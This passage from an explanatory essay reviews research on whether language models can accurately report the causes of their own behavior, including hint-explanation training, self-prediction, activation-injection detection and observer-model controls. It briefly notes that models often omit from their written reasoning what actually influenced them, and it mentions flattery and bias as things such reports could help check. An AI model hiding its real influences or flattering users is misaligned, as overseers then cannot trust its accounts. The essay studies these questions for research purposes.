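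The penalty didn't work perfectly, so the model's behavior drifted during training and some of the replies it was trained on became false. Despite this training, the model's explanations usually matched its new behavior when the old and new behavior called for different explanations. They did so 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted much further, and its explanations fitted its old behavior better than its new behavior.

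Learning to say "my answer would change to B" might make a model more likely to answer B, so those figures could reflect behavior that changed to match the explanations. An experiment by Guo and colleagues counts against this. They taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain itself only on ordinary ones. It then correctly explained its behavior on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned.

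The explanations used in training didn't have to come from the same model. The researchers also trained Qwen on replies that were correct for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different company. These matched the correct replies for Qwen on only 53% of examples. Qwen still described its own behavior better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Guo and colleagues also overwrote activations at many points in the network. They found that changes that moved the model's answer also moved its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This fits what Atkinson and colleagues found on a quite different task.

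The explanations are narrow, though. The question specifies which hint to consider, so the model never has to identify what influenced it, and models often leave such influences out of their written reasoning. The model could also answer by silently working through the original question again without the hint and reporting the result. That ability would be useful for checking models for flattery or bias, but it involves predicting an answer and doesn't require access to how the model produced one. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of task, so it is unclear whether the skill would transfer to others.

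### A second model as the observer

For a language model, the equivalent of Nisbett and Wilson's observer control is to test whether the model can describe its own behavior better than a second model with the same information can. In a 2024 experiment that Plunkett and colleagues describe, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and trained other models to predict the same answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other models did, which suggests that it used information beyond its record of past behavior. But like the model answering questions about hints, it might have just worked out its answer and reported it.

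Choosing the second model is difficult. If it is less capable than the first or very different from it, it may describe the first model less accurately than the first describes itself, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues cite work by Siyuan Song and colleagues on judgments about language, in which similarity accounted for most of a model's apparent advantage at describing itself, because similar models could describe it nearly as well. But making the second model as similar as possible doesn't solve the problem, since a perfect copy would have whatever access the original has and would always do equally well.

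The original GPT-4o in the hidden-weights experiment is a weak observer by this standard. It hadn't learned the new preferences or seen the choices, so the comparison with it could show only that common sense wasn't enough to infer the weights. An outsider who saw the choices could have done very well, because the researchers judged the reports against weights they had fitted to choices. Morris's observers saw the choices and were still less accurate than the choosers. The human study is therefore better evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge of oneself that no outsider with the same public information could have. The model studies are better evidence about where the reports come from, because the researchers knew which preferences they had installed and could look for them inside the models.

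Models do much worse when asked about an internal event with no obvious connection to a choice. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), the experimenter altered some of the activations of eight open models as they answered questions, or only pretended to, and then asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. The pooled score for the main set of trials was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet in the two models where the experimenter had calibrated the strength of the change, a simple statistical test could detect it from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report.

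One of the eight models always gave the same answer but was less confident in it when something had actually changed. A model trained for this task correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even when the kind of change wasn't in its training. As with decision weights, training can greatly improve an initially poor report. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara notes that larger ones might do better. In 2025 Jack Lindsey found that large Claude models could sometimes detect when he had added a concept to their activations, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Other researchers have since questioned whether such models detect a change in their own state or only that something is odd, since they can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input text.

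Part of the remaining dispute is about what should count as introspection. Song and colleagues require privileged access, so a report that a similar model could match wouldn't qualify. Atkinson and colleagues require the report to be accurate and to share a cause with the behavior, even if an outsider could do as well. The more useful definition depends on the report's purpose. If a company wants a model's account of its hiring decisions to stay true after the next round of training, it needs the shared cause, and may not care that an outsider could infer the same weights from a few hundred decisions. Privileged access matters more when there are no such decisions to examine, but the model's report is also hardest to check in that case.
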